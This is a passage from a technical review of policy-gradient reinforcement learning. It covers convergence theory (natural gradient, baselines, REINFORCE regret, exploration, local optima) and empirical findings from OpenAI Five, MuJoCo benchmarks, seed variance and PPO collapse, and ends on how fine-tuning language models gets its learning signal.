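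Policy-gradient methods can follow either pattern. Take two actions that always pay 1 and 0.9, a uniform softmax policy, a step size $\eta$ of 0.4 and no baseline. Both rewards are positive, so each sample makes the sampled action more likely, even if it is the worse one. Under plain REINFORCE, these changes get smaller as the policy becomes more certain. The natural gradient, which takes the action's probability out of the update, has no such brake. With samples, only one action's reward is available at a time, and the update becomes

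$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\frac{r(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

for the sampled action $a$, with no change to the others. The table shows the better action's probability after an unlucky run of samples of the worse one.

| Samples of the worse action in a row | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 100 | $10^{-16}$ | 0.01 |

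With the natural gradient, the probability of the better action soon falls by about 30% each time that action isn't sampled, and about 16% of runs never sample it. With the plain gradient, the probability falls roughly as $1/(0.72\,t)$, so every run eventually samples the better action. The chance that a run still hasn't sampled it is 4% after ten updates and about 0.1% after a hundred.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the sampled natural gradient has a positive probability of converging to any action, including the worst. To compare algorithms, they measure how fast the total probability of the other actions would shrink if the policy sampled the same action forever. If it shrinks like $1/t^{\alpha}$, the algorithm has a "committal rate" of $\alpha$ for that action. The rate is 1 for the plain softmax gradient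 and infinite for the natural gradient. An algorithm with a rate above 1 for any suboptimal action is not guaranteed to reach the best action, because it has a positive probability of sampling the suboptimal one forever.

To converge quickly near the optimum, an algorithm needs a high committal rate for the best action. If it cannot tell in advance which action is best, it will usually commit to a bad action just as fast. Under mild conditions, the 2021 paper proves that such an algorithm can either be certain to reach the best action or have some chance of converging faster than $1/t$, but not both. The natural gradient converges exponentially with exact advantages, but with samples it therefore cannot converge that fast without some risk of missing the best action.

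One way to reduce the risk is to train several policies independently and keep the best. If 22% of runs fail, four runs will all fail only about 0.2% of the time, but they take four times as much training. Mei and colleagues suggest that this risk explains why practitioners often need several random seeds with TRPO and PPO, which resemble the natural gradient. That is plausible but unproven. Their theorems assume noiseless positive rewards, and they left open the effect of additions such as PPO's critic and clipping.

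### Baselines with equal variance and different outcomes

The choice of baseline can determine whether a run commits to an action too early. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two actions that pay 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. The worse action's reward minus the baseline is $0-(-1)=1$, so sampling that action raises its probability. Across three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs with the sampled natural gradient ended at the worse action.

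Chung and colleagues showed that noise does not explain the failures by comparing baselines with exactly the same variance. The variance of the gradient estimate is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at some value $b^*$, so $b^*+\epsilon$ and $b^*-\epsilon$ are equally noisy. They tested both on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the actions about 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time. Some of the 15 runs with $b^*-\tfrac12$ ended at the second-best action, while none did with $b^*+\tfrac12$.

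A low baseline makes most sampled actions look good, so the policy keeps repeating them. If the baseline is high, most sampled actions look bad and the policy shifts towards actions it has not just tried. A high baseline therefore slows convergence but makes the policy less likely to get stuck on a suboptimal one.

Even the minimum-variance baseline, $b^*$, can be too low. For the natural gradient, $b^*$ is an average of the rewards weighted by the inverse of each action's probability, so it depends mostly on the rewards of rare actions. If the policy is (0.05, 0.94, 0.01), then $b^*$ is about 0.17. The second action's reward of 0.7 is far above this, so each sample of that action raises its probability further. If the baseline is instead the policy's expected reward, 0.708, the same sample slightly lowers the action's probability.

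Chung and colleagues proved that, on a three-action problem of this kind, the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy, while a noisier baseline guarantees the best one. Any baseline between the two highest rewards gives this guarantee. For example, subtracting a baseline of 0.85 leaves 0.15 for the best action and −0.15 and −0.85 for the others, so every sample moves the policy in the right direction. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards, which is most of what the algorithm has to learn.

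*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy if the baseline is the policy's own expected reward. This baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which remains unbounded. As the policy comes to choose one action almost every time, its expected reward approaches that action's reward, so further samples of the action barely change the policy. However, the proof requires the exact expected reward, which real algorithms can only estimate.

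Another remedy is to collect data with a different policy from the one being trained. If the sampling policy always gives each action at least a 5% chance, the probability of never sampling the better of two actions in 200 draws is below 0.004%. Chung and colleagues proved that, with importance weights to correct for the different sampling policy, the natural gradient converges with any bounded baseline, provided the minimum sampling probability shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. The weights add noise while the trained policy is close to uniform but remove it near deterministic policies, where runs get stuck. On long trajectories, though, the weights can become unmanageable.

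Baselines had the same effect in a task with many steps. Chung and colleagues placed an agent in one corner of a grid of four rooms. The two adjacent rooms contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contained a goal worth 1. They calculated the action values exactly, to remove errors in the critic, and averaged 50 runs. With a baseline one unit below the minimum-variance one, the policies quickly lost their randomness and ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines gave higher returns and more varied behaviour, although those policies had not fully converged by the end.

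### What plain stochastic gradients guarantee

The failures of the natural gradient did not settle whether plain REINFORCE could also converge to a suboptimal policy. Proving that its gradient tends to zero would not rule this out, because every deterministic policy, good or bad, is a stationary point of the softmax objective. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that REINFORCE with a small constant step size converges to the best action with probability 1 on a bandit with noisy rewards, provided no two actions have the same average reward.

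Standard theory calls for step sizes that shrink over time because it assumes that the noise stays constant while the gradient shrinks near a stationary point. On a bandit, the noise shrinks too, because near a deterministic policy almost every sample is of the same action, and the softmax multiplies that action's update by one minus its probability, which is close to zero. The proof also shows that no action's probability falls faster than $1/t$, which is slow enough for the policy to try every action infinitely often, as in the second example above.

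*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to any constant step size. Early commitment in a bandit is therefore never permanent under plain REINFORCE, but it can last a very long time. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, now with a step size of 1, the better action's probability falls roughly as $1/(1.8\,t)$ over $t$ consecutive updates that don't sample it. The chance of not having tried it yet falls only as $t^{-0.56}$, so a hundred times as many updates reduce that chance by a factor of 13. Chung and colleagues also saw plain-gradient runs stay near the worse action when the baseline was negative, even though they had proved that such runs eventually converge.

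Theorists measure this cost by regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. If regret grows logarithmically with the number of trials, the average loss per trial quickly approaches zero, but if it grows linearly, the policy keeps losing reward at the same rate. For two actions, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp threshold for the step size, proportional to the difference $\Delta$ between the two average rewards. Regret is always logarithmic below this threshold but can grow as a power of the number of trials above it.

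*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) replaces the separate updates with a continuous random process, which is easier to analyse and which Lattimore believes is a close approximation. For two actions whose mean rewards differ by $\Delta=0.1$, with a step size of 0.05 and a reward standard deviation of 1, the paper's upper bound on expected regret over a million trials is about 116, compared with a regret of 100,000 for always choosing the worse action.

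The problem is much harder with more than two actions. With only two, the expected update always increases the better action's lead, but with more, a suboptimal action that starts ahead can pull further ahead. This can happen even with exact gradients, although starting from a uniform policy prevents it. With sampled gradients, a uniform start may not be enough, because chance can put a suboptimal action ahead early in training.

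Lattimore constructed a bandit with two nearly equal good actions and many bad ones. Early in training, both good actions gain probability at the expense of the bad ones, and which gains more depends on noise. By the time the bad actions have almost no probability left, one of the good actions has nearly all of it, and it may be the worse one. Regret then grows linearly with the number of trials unless the step size is of order $\Delta^2$ or smaller, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the good actions' mean rewards. For $\Delta=0.01$, the step size must be of order 0.0001 or smaller, whereas 0.01 would be about right with only two actions.

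This result is compatible with guaranteed convergence because it applies only up to a horizon that grows exponentially with the number of actions, and the policy eventually recovers, though far too late. Lattimore expects that linear regret requires more than three actions.

There is a guarantee for small steps, but it is weak. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, returned to separate updates and proved that regret over $n$ trials with $k$ actions is of order $k\log k\,\log n/\eta$ if

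$$\eta \le \frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nk)},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest shortfalls of a suboptimal action. With ten actions, shortfalls between 0.1 and 1 and a million trials, the step size must be below about 0.000005. The bound on regret then exceeds the million that the worst possible policy would lose, so it says nothing at that horizon.

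The best step size is still unsettled. In the same paper, Lattimore reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small error in the 2023 argument for logarithmic regret, and that a corrected argument probably gives regret that grows as a power of the logarithm. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) derives logarithmic regret in the continuous model for step sizes up to the order of $1/k$, a limit that Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. If this bound also holds for Lattimore's construction, the constant in front of the logarithm must be exponentially large in the number of actions.

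### Situations the policy never reaches

When a task has many steps, the policy must reach a situation before it can learn what to do there, unlike in a bandit, where every action is available at every trial. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and a wrong choice ends the trajectory. The only reward is 1 for completing the sequence. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, or about once in a million trajectories. Every other trajectory returns zero, so REINFORCE without a baseline does not change the policy.

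The policy stays random until its first success, so early commitment is not the cause. Different random seeds mainly change how long each run takes to reach that success. The exact gradient is only about 0.0000005 on each correct choice's logit, so exact gradient ascent with a step size of 1 would need on the order of 100,000 updates to leave this plateau.

Progress can be fast once a success occurs. With a step size of 1, a single REINFORCE update raises the probability of each correct choice from 50% to 73%, and the probability of completing the sequence from one in a million to about one in 530. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of completing the sequence rises only to about one in 400,000. Larger steps increase these probabilities more after a rare success, but on other tasks they raise the risk of committing early to a suboptimal policy.

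The odds are even worse if wrong choices carry the policy back towards the start. A policy that moves forward a quarter of the time and back the rest has about a one in 1.7 billion chance of getting from the first step to the twentieth before falling back to the start. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues used such a chain to prove that the exact gradient can be exponentially small in the chain's length. Many of the higher derivatives are equally small, so also using the objective's curvature would help little.

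Training can avoid this difficulty if some trajectories start further along. If the starting position is uniform over the 20 positions, a random policy succeeds about 5% of the time, mostly from the last few positions. It learns those choices first, and then the earlier choices start to pay off. Theorists measure how well the starting positions cover the task by the distribution mismatch coefficient,

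$$D=\max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\rho(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the probability that training starts in situation $s$, and $d^*(s)$ is the share of time that the best policy spends there. Kakade and Langford used this ratio in 2002 in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, where they also proposed restarting training from a wider range of situations.

Cen and Chi give the resulting form of gradient domination, which Agarwal and colleagues proved for methods that adjust action probabilities directly:

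$$J^*-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\pi'}\;(\pi'-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_\pi J(\pi).$$

The maximum on the right is the largest gain that the gradient predicts from moving to any other policy. If the gradient predicts no gain from any move and $D$ is finite, the policy is optimal. If the best policy visits a situation from which training never starts, $D$ is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

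On the 20-step task, the best policy spends about a twentieth of its time at each position, ignoring discounting. With uniform starts, $D$ is about 1. If 99.9% of trajectories start at the beginning and the rest start evenly across the other positions, $D$ is about 1,000. The upper bound on the number of updates contains $D^2$, so it is roughly a million times larger than with uniform starts, though real training may need fewer updates than the bound.

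Uniform starts also change what the algorithm optimises, which becomes the average return over all starting positions. If training starts equally often from each of 20 positions but users always start from the first, the gap to the best return in use can be up to 20 times the average gap in training. An average gap of 0.001 could therefore mean a gap of 0.02 in use. Uniform starts also require a simulator that can begin from any position, or some other way of reaching the later ones.

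### Rewards for exploring

An entropy bonus does not solve the 20-step task, because the random policy already has the highest possible entropy and succeeds only once in a million trajectories. Choosing actions randomly in each situation does not ensure that the policy visits many situations. Agarwal and colleagues also analysed a stronger penalty, a log barrier, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. According to Cen and Chi, their bound for this method still contains $D^2$.

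A more direct approach rewards the policy for reaching situations it has rarely visited, for example with a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit. On the 20-step task, the policy would then receive a bonus as soon as it reached each new position. An ideal explorer could return to the furthest position it had reached and test both choices there, so it would need at most two trajectories per position, or 40 in all. A policy-gradient method needs more because it has to learn to return to the furthest position, but it no longer has to guess all 20 choices at once.

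An exploration bonus must last long enough for the policy to learn to return to a new position. If it fades sooner, the policy may stop going there. Counting visits to set the bonus also fails when exactly the same situation rarely occurs twice, as with camera images.

PC-PG, which Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues published in 2020, addresses both difficulties. It keeps its earlier policies and uses them to start new trajectories, so the policy in training can begin from any region they have reached. It adds a reward bonus for actions and situations whose features differ from those the earlier policies have covered, and trains the next policy with a natural gradient. Chung and colleagues list it among the policy-gradient methods with proven convergence. The proof bounds the number of trajectories by a polynomial in the horizon, the accuracy and the number of features, but it relies on features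 that describe the environment well. If two situations have similar features but need different behaviour, the bonus may disappear before the policy has learned to handle both.

### Local optima in a restricted policy class

Exact gradients and full coverage of every situation are still not enough if the policy cannot adjust its choices independently. Consider a bandit with three actions and a policy with only one parameter, $\theta$. The actions have features −1, 0 and 1 and rewards 1, 0 and 0.6. The policy is a softmax whose logits are $\theta$ times the features, so a very negative $\theta$ means choosing the first action and a very positive one means choosing the third. The expected reward is

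$$J(\theta)=\frac{e^{-\theta}+0.6\,e^{\theta}}{e^{-\theta}+1+e^{\theta}}.$$

The derivative equals the covariance between the feature and the reward under the current policy. At $\theta=0$ it is −0.133, so gradient ascent lowers $\theta$ and the expected reward rises from 0.533 towards 1. At $\theta=1$ the policy is roughly (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) and the derivative is +0.028, so gradient ascent raises $\theta$ and the expected reward rises from 0.489 towards 0.6. $J$ has its minimum of about 0.485 at $\theta\approx0.751$, so gradient ascent moves towards the reward of 1 if it starts below that point and towards 0.6 if it starts above it.

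Training settles on a suboptimal policy here because the only route from the third action to the first passes through policies that often choose the middle action, which gives no reward. The policy class has enough capacity, since it contains policies arbitrarily close to always choosing the best action. With a separate logit for each action, exact gradient ascent from the same starting probabilities would eventually reach the best action, because it could raise the first action's logit directly.

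A larger batch does not help here and can hurt, because it makes updates more precise. From $\theta=0.8$, a precise update moves the policy away from the dividing point, while a noisy one might carry it across by luck. Under early commitment, by contrast, better gradient estimates prevent most failures.

A policy class can also exclude the best policy. If the rewards in the example are 0, 1 and 0, the best action is the middle one, but no value of $\theta$ gives it a probability above one third. Gradient ascent finds the best policy in the class, at $\theta=0$, but its expected reward is only 0.333. Only a different set of features would improve the result.

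Having few parameters does not always create local optima. If the rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, they fall as the feature rises, so the covariance is negative at every $\theta$ and training approaches a reward of 1 from any start. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a more general result for bandits: under certain conditions on the rewards and features, REINFORCE with no more features than actions converges to the best action for any constant step size.

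### Conditions that exclude bad stationary points

For tasks with several steps, Bhandari and Russo gave general conditions in *Global Optimality Guarantees for Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). Their argument uses the policy gradient theorem, by which the gradient of $J$ at the current policy equals that of a simpler objective with fixed visit frequencies and action values. Maximising this simpler objective means choosing the best action in each situation, assuming the current policy takes over afterwards.

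A suboptimal policy cannot be a stationary point if training covers every situation, the simpler objective has no bad stationary points, and, for each policy in the class, the class also contains the improved policy that optimizes that objective. Under these conditions, if the current policy is suboptimal, a better action exists in some situation, the class can represent the change, and the gradient points towards it.

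The two-move game from the first section shows how these conditions can fail. Playing A twice returns 0.6, playing B twice returns 1, and playing one of each returns 0. A policy with separate probabilities for its first move, its move after A and its move after B can get stuck always playing A. Changing only its first move to B would lower its return from 0.6 to 0, because it would still play A second. It never learns to follow B with B, because it never plays B first. If some games start after B has already been played, the policy learns to follow it with B, and B then becomes the better first move.

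Now let a single probability $p$ of playing A govern all three situations. Starting a third of the games in each situation no longer removes the local optimum. The average return is

$$\tfrac13\big[0.6p^2+(1-p)^2+0.6p+(1-p)\big],$$

and gradient ascent from any $p$ above 0.75 still ends at always playing A. The improved policy would play A after A and B after B, and no single value of $p$ can represent that.

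The linear quadratic regulator meets the conditions even though it has far fewer parameters than situations. Fazel and colleagues analysed policy gradients for this problem in 2018. In its simplest form, a controller sees a position $x$ and makes a move $u$, the next position is $x+u$, and each step costs $x^2+u^2$. If the controller always moves by $u=-kx$, the total cost from $x=1$ is

$$\frac{1+k^2}{2k-k^2}$$

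for $k$ between 0 and 2, the range in which the position approaches zero. The only stationary point in that range is $k\approx0.618$, with the minimum cost of about 1.618. For this kind of system, the improved version of a linear controller is always another linear controller, and the cost of the next move is a convex function of that move. With several dimensions the overall cost is generally not convex in the controller's parameters, but it still has no bad stationary points within the stable range. The starting positions must vary in every direction, or training may never reveal how to control some of them.

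Neural networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, if at all. A large network may represent the improved policy closely, and additional parameters may let training get around barriers like the one in the three-action example. But the simpler objective must also have no bad stationary points as a function of the network's weights, and no general theorem guarantees this. An update that improves the response to one prompt can worsen the response to another. Ordinary training also does not ensure full coverage of the relevant situations.

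Proofs about language models tend to simplify the network. Huang and colleagues obtain their complete convergence guarantees by freezing the pretrained features, training only a linear layer on top of them, and assuming that the reward is linear in the same features. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so these guarantees don't cover it. Other theorems, such as the one by Cesani and colleagues, allow for local optima through an error term $\psi$, but nobody knows how to calculate $\psi$ for a large network before training it.

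## What experiments in games and robot control show

The convergence theorems do not cover the large neural networks that play games and control robots, so most evidence about these networks comes from training them and comparing the results. Some projects have used thousands of years of simulated experience. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different policies.

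### Experience used in two large projects

OpenAI Five learned the team strategy game Dota 2 by playing against itself with PPO, and it beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, on batches of 1 to 3 million time steps, where a single game lasts about 20,000. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) puts the total experience at 40,000 years, whereas a person who has practised for 10,000 hours has played for just over one year. This total is consistent with Berner and colleagues' figure of two million frames every two seconds. At 30 frames per second of play, that rate gives about 16,000 years in 180 days, or 82,000 if each of the team's five heroes counts separately.

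OpenAI also used PPO to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in a simulator. The training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, generated over several months on 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

Both totals include experience from training done while the engineers were still changing the network and the simulator. When Berner and colleagues trained a new Dota policy from scratch with the final settings, it took two months and a fifth of the computation to reach a win rate of over 98% against OpenAI Five.

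In smaller runs of about a week, Berner and colleagues tested what slows learning. With batches eight times as large, the policy reached the same skill in 40% as many updates but used about 3.2 times as much data. Gradient noise must therefore have caused part of the slowness. The benefit might have been greater if they had retuned the learning rate for each batch size.

Old data also slowed training considerably, even when the policy that produced it was only about 256 gradient steps behind. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the policy from becoming competent. Each test changed only one setting, so the slowdown came from the data, but the tests do not show how much was due to bias in the gradient and how much to overfitting to repeated data. The final system aimed to use each piece of data only once, even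 though PPO allows reuse.

### Comparisons on standard tasks

Most research uses much smaller tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple robots learn to hop, walk or run. Published comparisons typically stop after 1 to 10 million time steps. Unlike PPO and TRPO, off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) store old data and keep learning from it.

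Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, compared several of these methods with an even simpler one. The simpler method makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and runs one trajectory with the change and one with its opposite. After many such pairs, it moves the parameters towards the changes that did better, in proportion to the difference in return. Its policies are linear, with no neural network. The table shows the highest average return each method reached.

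| Task | Time steps | Random search | SAC | DDPG | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 | 1,100 | 1,250 |
| Two-legged walking | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Running | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 | 6,500 | 1,800 |
| Four-legged walking | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 | 200 | 0 |

SAC did much better than TRPO on all four tasks. After 1 million steps, random search scored higher than PPO on hopping (3,047 against 2,300) and running (2,345 against 1,900), but much lower on two-legged walking (894 against 3,500).

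These comparisons are only approximate. Mania and colleagues read the other methods' results off graphs in earlier papers, and they chose their own method's settings using the same three random seeds (numbers that fix all the random choices in a run) they used to evaluate it. Several MuJoCo tasks also give a bonus for every step a robot stays upright, which Mania and colleagues left out during training and restored for evaluation. With the bonus included, random search found policies that simply stood still, because a humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps gets a total reward of nearly 5,000.

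Off-policy learning is not always more efficient. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) found that DDPG outscored PPO on a running task, 5,037 to 3,043, but scored lower on a hopping task, 1,632 to 2,715. The hopping robot falls easily, and they suggest that DDPG's exploration noise can cause sudden failures in such unstable tasks.

Random search can compete with policy-gradient methods partly because it explores fewer dimensions. In an example from *Exploration in Action Space* (2020), random search over the policy's parameters explores only 17 dimensions, while random changes to the actions of a trajectory explore 6,000. This advantage should disappear for large networks. OpenAI Five had about 159 million parameters. Berner and colleagues considered several algorithms early in that project, including evolution strategies, a form of random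 search, and PPO was the first to make progress.

Model-based methods, which learn to predict how the environment responds and use the predictions to choose actions, can need even less data. When Mania and colleagues tested random search on a linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics, it found nearly optimal controllers but needed more samples than model-based methods. Linear dynamics are easy to learn, so model-based methods may have a smaller advantage on harder tasks.

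### Differences between seeds

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on the running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly ($p = 0.0016$), even though the algorithm was the same. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns readers against drawing conclusions from one lucky seed.

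Mania and colleagues ran random search with 100 seeds per task. It succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on two-legged walking. At a success rate of 20%, an experiment with three seeds has a 51% chance of producing no successes.

Some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more training, while others had settled on locally optimal behaviour. Some humanoids learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. All runs started from the same parameters, so the differences between good and bad runs must have come from randomness during training. PPO and TRPO usually also start from random network weights, which makes it harder to tell whether a poor run started badly, committed to one behaviour too early or reached a local optimum.

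A learning curve can also look good when the policy is poor. On the swimming task, Henderson and colleagues describe a local optimum in which the robot curls up and flails, earning a return of about 130. The curve rises and levels off as it would in successful training, so the failure to swim is visible only on video.

### Effects of the code

Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on the running task with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. When they gave PPO a larger policy network on the hopping task, its return fell from 2,790 to 61. The larger network can also represent good policies, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure. Each update changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much as the smaller network's, measured by KL divergence, so the steps were probably too large.

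*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why PPO usually beats TRPO. The standard PPO program contains nine additions that papers mention only briefly or not at all, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues removed these additions from PPO and gave similar ones to TRPO, training at least 80 agents for each result in the table.

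| Method | Walking | Hopping | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO scores 470 points higher than plain TRPO on the hopping task, but only 47 points higher when TRPO has the same additions as standard PPO. On the humanoid task, TRPO with the additions beats PPO. Clipping seems to matter less than its reputation suggests. PPO without clipping did clearly worse only on the walking task, and even with clipping, some action probabilities moved well outside the permitted range.

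These results show that the additions matter, but not which theoretical problem they solve. Rescaling the rewards changes the size of the steps, lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of noise late in training, and different initial weights change where the search begins. Each of these three made a difference in a separate test of four of the additions.

### Maps of the return surface

Researchers can map how the return depends on a policy's parameters by changing the parameters slightly and measuring the return again. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, did this first on a 5 × 5 grid, where they could calculate the gradient exactly. The agent started in one corner, and two other corners held a larger and a smaller reward. About 25% of the random initial policies ended up going to the smaller reward.

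The experiment had no sampling noise and every square had its own logits, so neither noise nor a restricted policy class can explain these failures. The failed policies lay in a very flat region of the objective, separated from the good policies by a valley of poor ones. No run failed when training included an entropy bonus that faded over time. As in the theory of exact gradients, the bonus helped by changing the shape of the objective. Longer training might also have escaped the flat region.

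Ahmed and colleagues trained linear controllers on three MuJoCo tasks, adding random noise to the actions and keeping the amount fixed within each run but varying it between runs. On hopping and walking, the policies from noisier runs ended with 2 to 8 times the return of those from the least noisy runs, even when evaluated without noise. The best learning rate was also ten times as high with the most noise as with the least. The noisier objective rose steadily along a straight line from one poor hopping policy to a good one, so the noise had removed the barrier between them. But on the running task, the amount of noise hardly affected the final return, and they found no such paths. These runs used sampled gradients, so better exploration may account for some of the gains.

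Good policies can also lie close to very bad ones. When Mania and colleagues trained the humanoid, the returns of slightly changed policies became more spread out as training went on, because a small change could make a robot that had been doing well fall early. Without a correction for this spread, the updates after 300 iterations would have been a thousand times as large as at the start. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that long tasks make the surface being optimized more irregular, and that ending an episode when the robot falls adds sudden jumps.

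*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how large a random change to a trained policy's parameters must be before half of the changed copies fail. On a set of small control and grid tasks, policies trained with evolution strategies typically tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those tolerated by PPO policies, depending on the definition of failure. Evolution strategies effectively optimise the average return of slightly changed copies of a policy, so they should favour policies whose return stays high under small changes to their parameters.

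The surface is smooth in places. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found almost spherical peaks around PPO and SAC policies on four MuJoCo tasks. Directly optimising the torques at every time step gave a far more irregular surface. But any plot of the surface covers only a few of the possible directions, and Ahmed and colleagues warn that random changes to a large network's parameters can miss the directions that matter.

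### How a network can lose the ability to learn

PPO can also lose a good policy after finding it. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO with a constant learning rate on six Atari video games and four MuJoCo tasks. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the tasks.

As a policy improves, it reaches new situations, and the policy network has to keep adapting to them. During training, the values entering the network's last hidden layer, whose outputs determine the action probabilities, grew steadily larger. The layer's outputs eventually varied in fewer independent ways, which made it harder for the network to tell situations apart. This loss of variety occurred in five of the six games and in seven of eight MuJoCo setups.

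In the worst cases, most units in the layer output zero for every input, and the policy then chose actions with the same, nearly uniform probabilities in every situation. A unit that always outputs zero also has a gradient of zero, so further training cannot easily revive it. Entropy is high in this failure, whereas it falls in early commitment, so someone watching only for low entropy would miss the problem.

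Moalla and colleagues also directly tested the network's ability to learn. They took copies of the network from different points in training and trained each for the same number of steps to match the outputs of a random network. Later copies had higher error, which rose sharply around the time of the collapse. In the Atari game Phoenix, the outputs of the critic's last hidden layer were still quite varied when the policy failed, so the critic did not cause the collapse.

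PPO's clipping is meant to prevent such drastic changes, but it becomes less effective when the network represents different situations in similar ways. Suppose a policy chooses action A half the time in each of two situations, and any change to A's logit in the first causes a change three times as large in the second. Clipping allows data from the first situation to raise A's probability there to 60%. Because the network uses the same weights for both situations, that update also raises A's probability in the second to 77%, well past the 60% limit.

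Taking more gradient steps on each batch made the collapse happen sooner, but it also happened with fewer steps if training ran long enough. Moalla and colleagues tried several remedies, including proximal feature optimisation, which penalises changes to the values entering the last hidden layer. These remedies reduced the collapse and made clipping more effective. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because changing the network's internal representation also changed the outcome.

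OpenAI Five may have had a similar problem. The original run levelled off at a lower skill than a new policy trained from scratch, despite using five times as much computation. But the new policy was also trained with the final settings from the start, and Berner and colleagues did not determine whether the fresh start or the settings explained its higher skill.

### When simulation is cheap

The number of samples matters less when a simulator can produce them quickly. Mania and colleagues' random search needed about 143,000 episodes to train the humanoid to a return of 6,000. A real robot making one attempt per minute would need 99 days without a break to complete that many. In simulation, half of 100 runs reached that return within 21 minutes on one machine with 48 processors. TRPO took about a day, and evolution strategies took about ten minutes on 1,440 processors.

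The robot hand likewise gathered its 13,000 years of experience in several months because thousands of processor cores worked in parallel. Its training randomly varied the simulated friction, gravity and other conditions to prepare the policy for a real hand, which no simulator reproduces exactly. Without a sufficiently accurate simulator, a robot has to collect its experience in real time.

When simulation takes little compute, researchers can repeat the training and keep the best policy, but training can still get stuck in local optima and the network can still lose its ability to learn.

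## Where the learning signal comes from when a language model is fine-tuned

The networks that learned to play Dota 2 and to walk in a simulator started from random weights and had to find every useful behaviour by trial and error. A language model could hardly learn that way. If its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and a prompt has one acceptable answer, five tokens long, a policy that picks tokens at random writes that answer about once in $3 \times 10^{22}$ attempts. A pretrained model that answers correctly 10% of the time needs ten attempts on average.

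Most of the exploration happens before reinforcement learning begins, because the policy gradient shifts probability among responses that the model already writes. It can do so only if those responses earn different rewards.

### An early dispute about machine translation

Before chatbots became common, researchers tried policy gradients on translation systems, with modest results. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the method helped only where the pretrained system was already nearly right.

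They simulated the choice of a single token, taking the starting probabilities over about 30,700 tokens from a real translation system. Choosing the target token gave a reward of 2, choosing any other token among the ten most probable gave 1, and choosing any of the rest gave 0. REINFORCE made the target the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most probable. If it started below fourth, its probability barely rose even after a million steps, roughly the number they estimated for a real training run. Learning stalled in a similar way in the three-action example with exact gradients.

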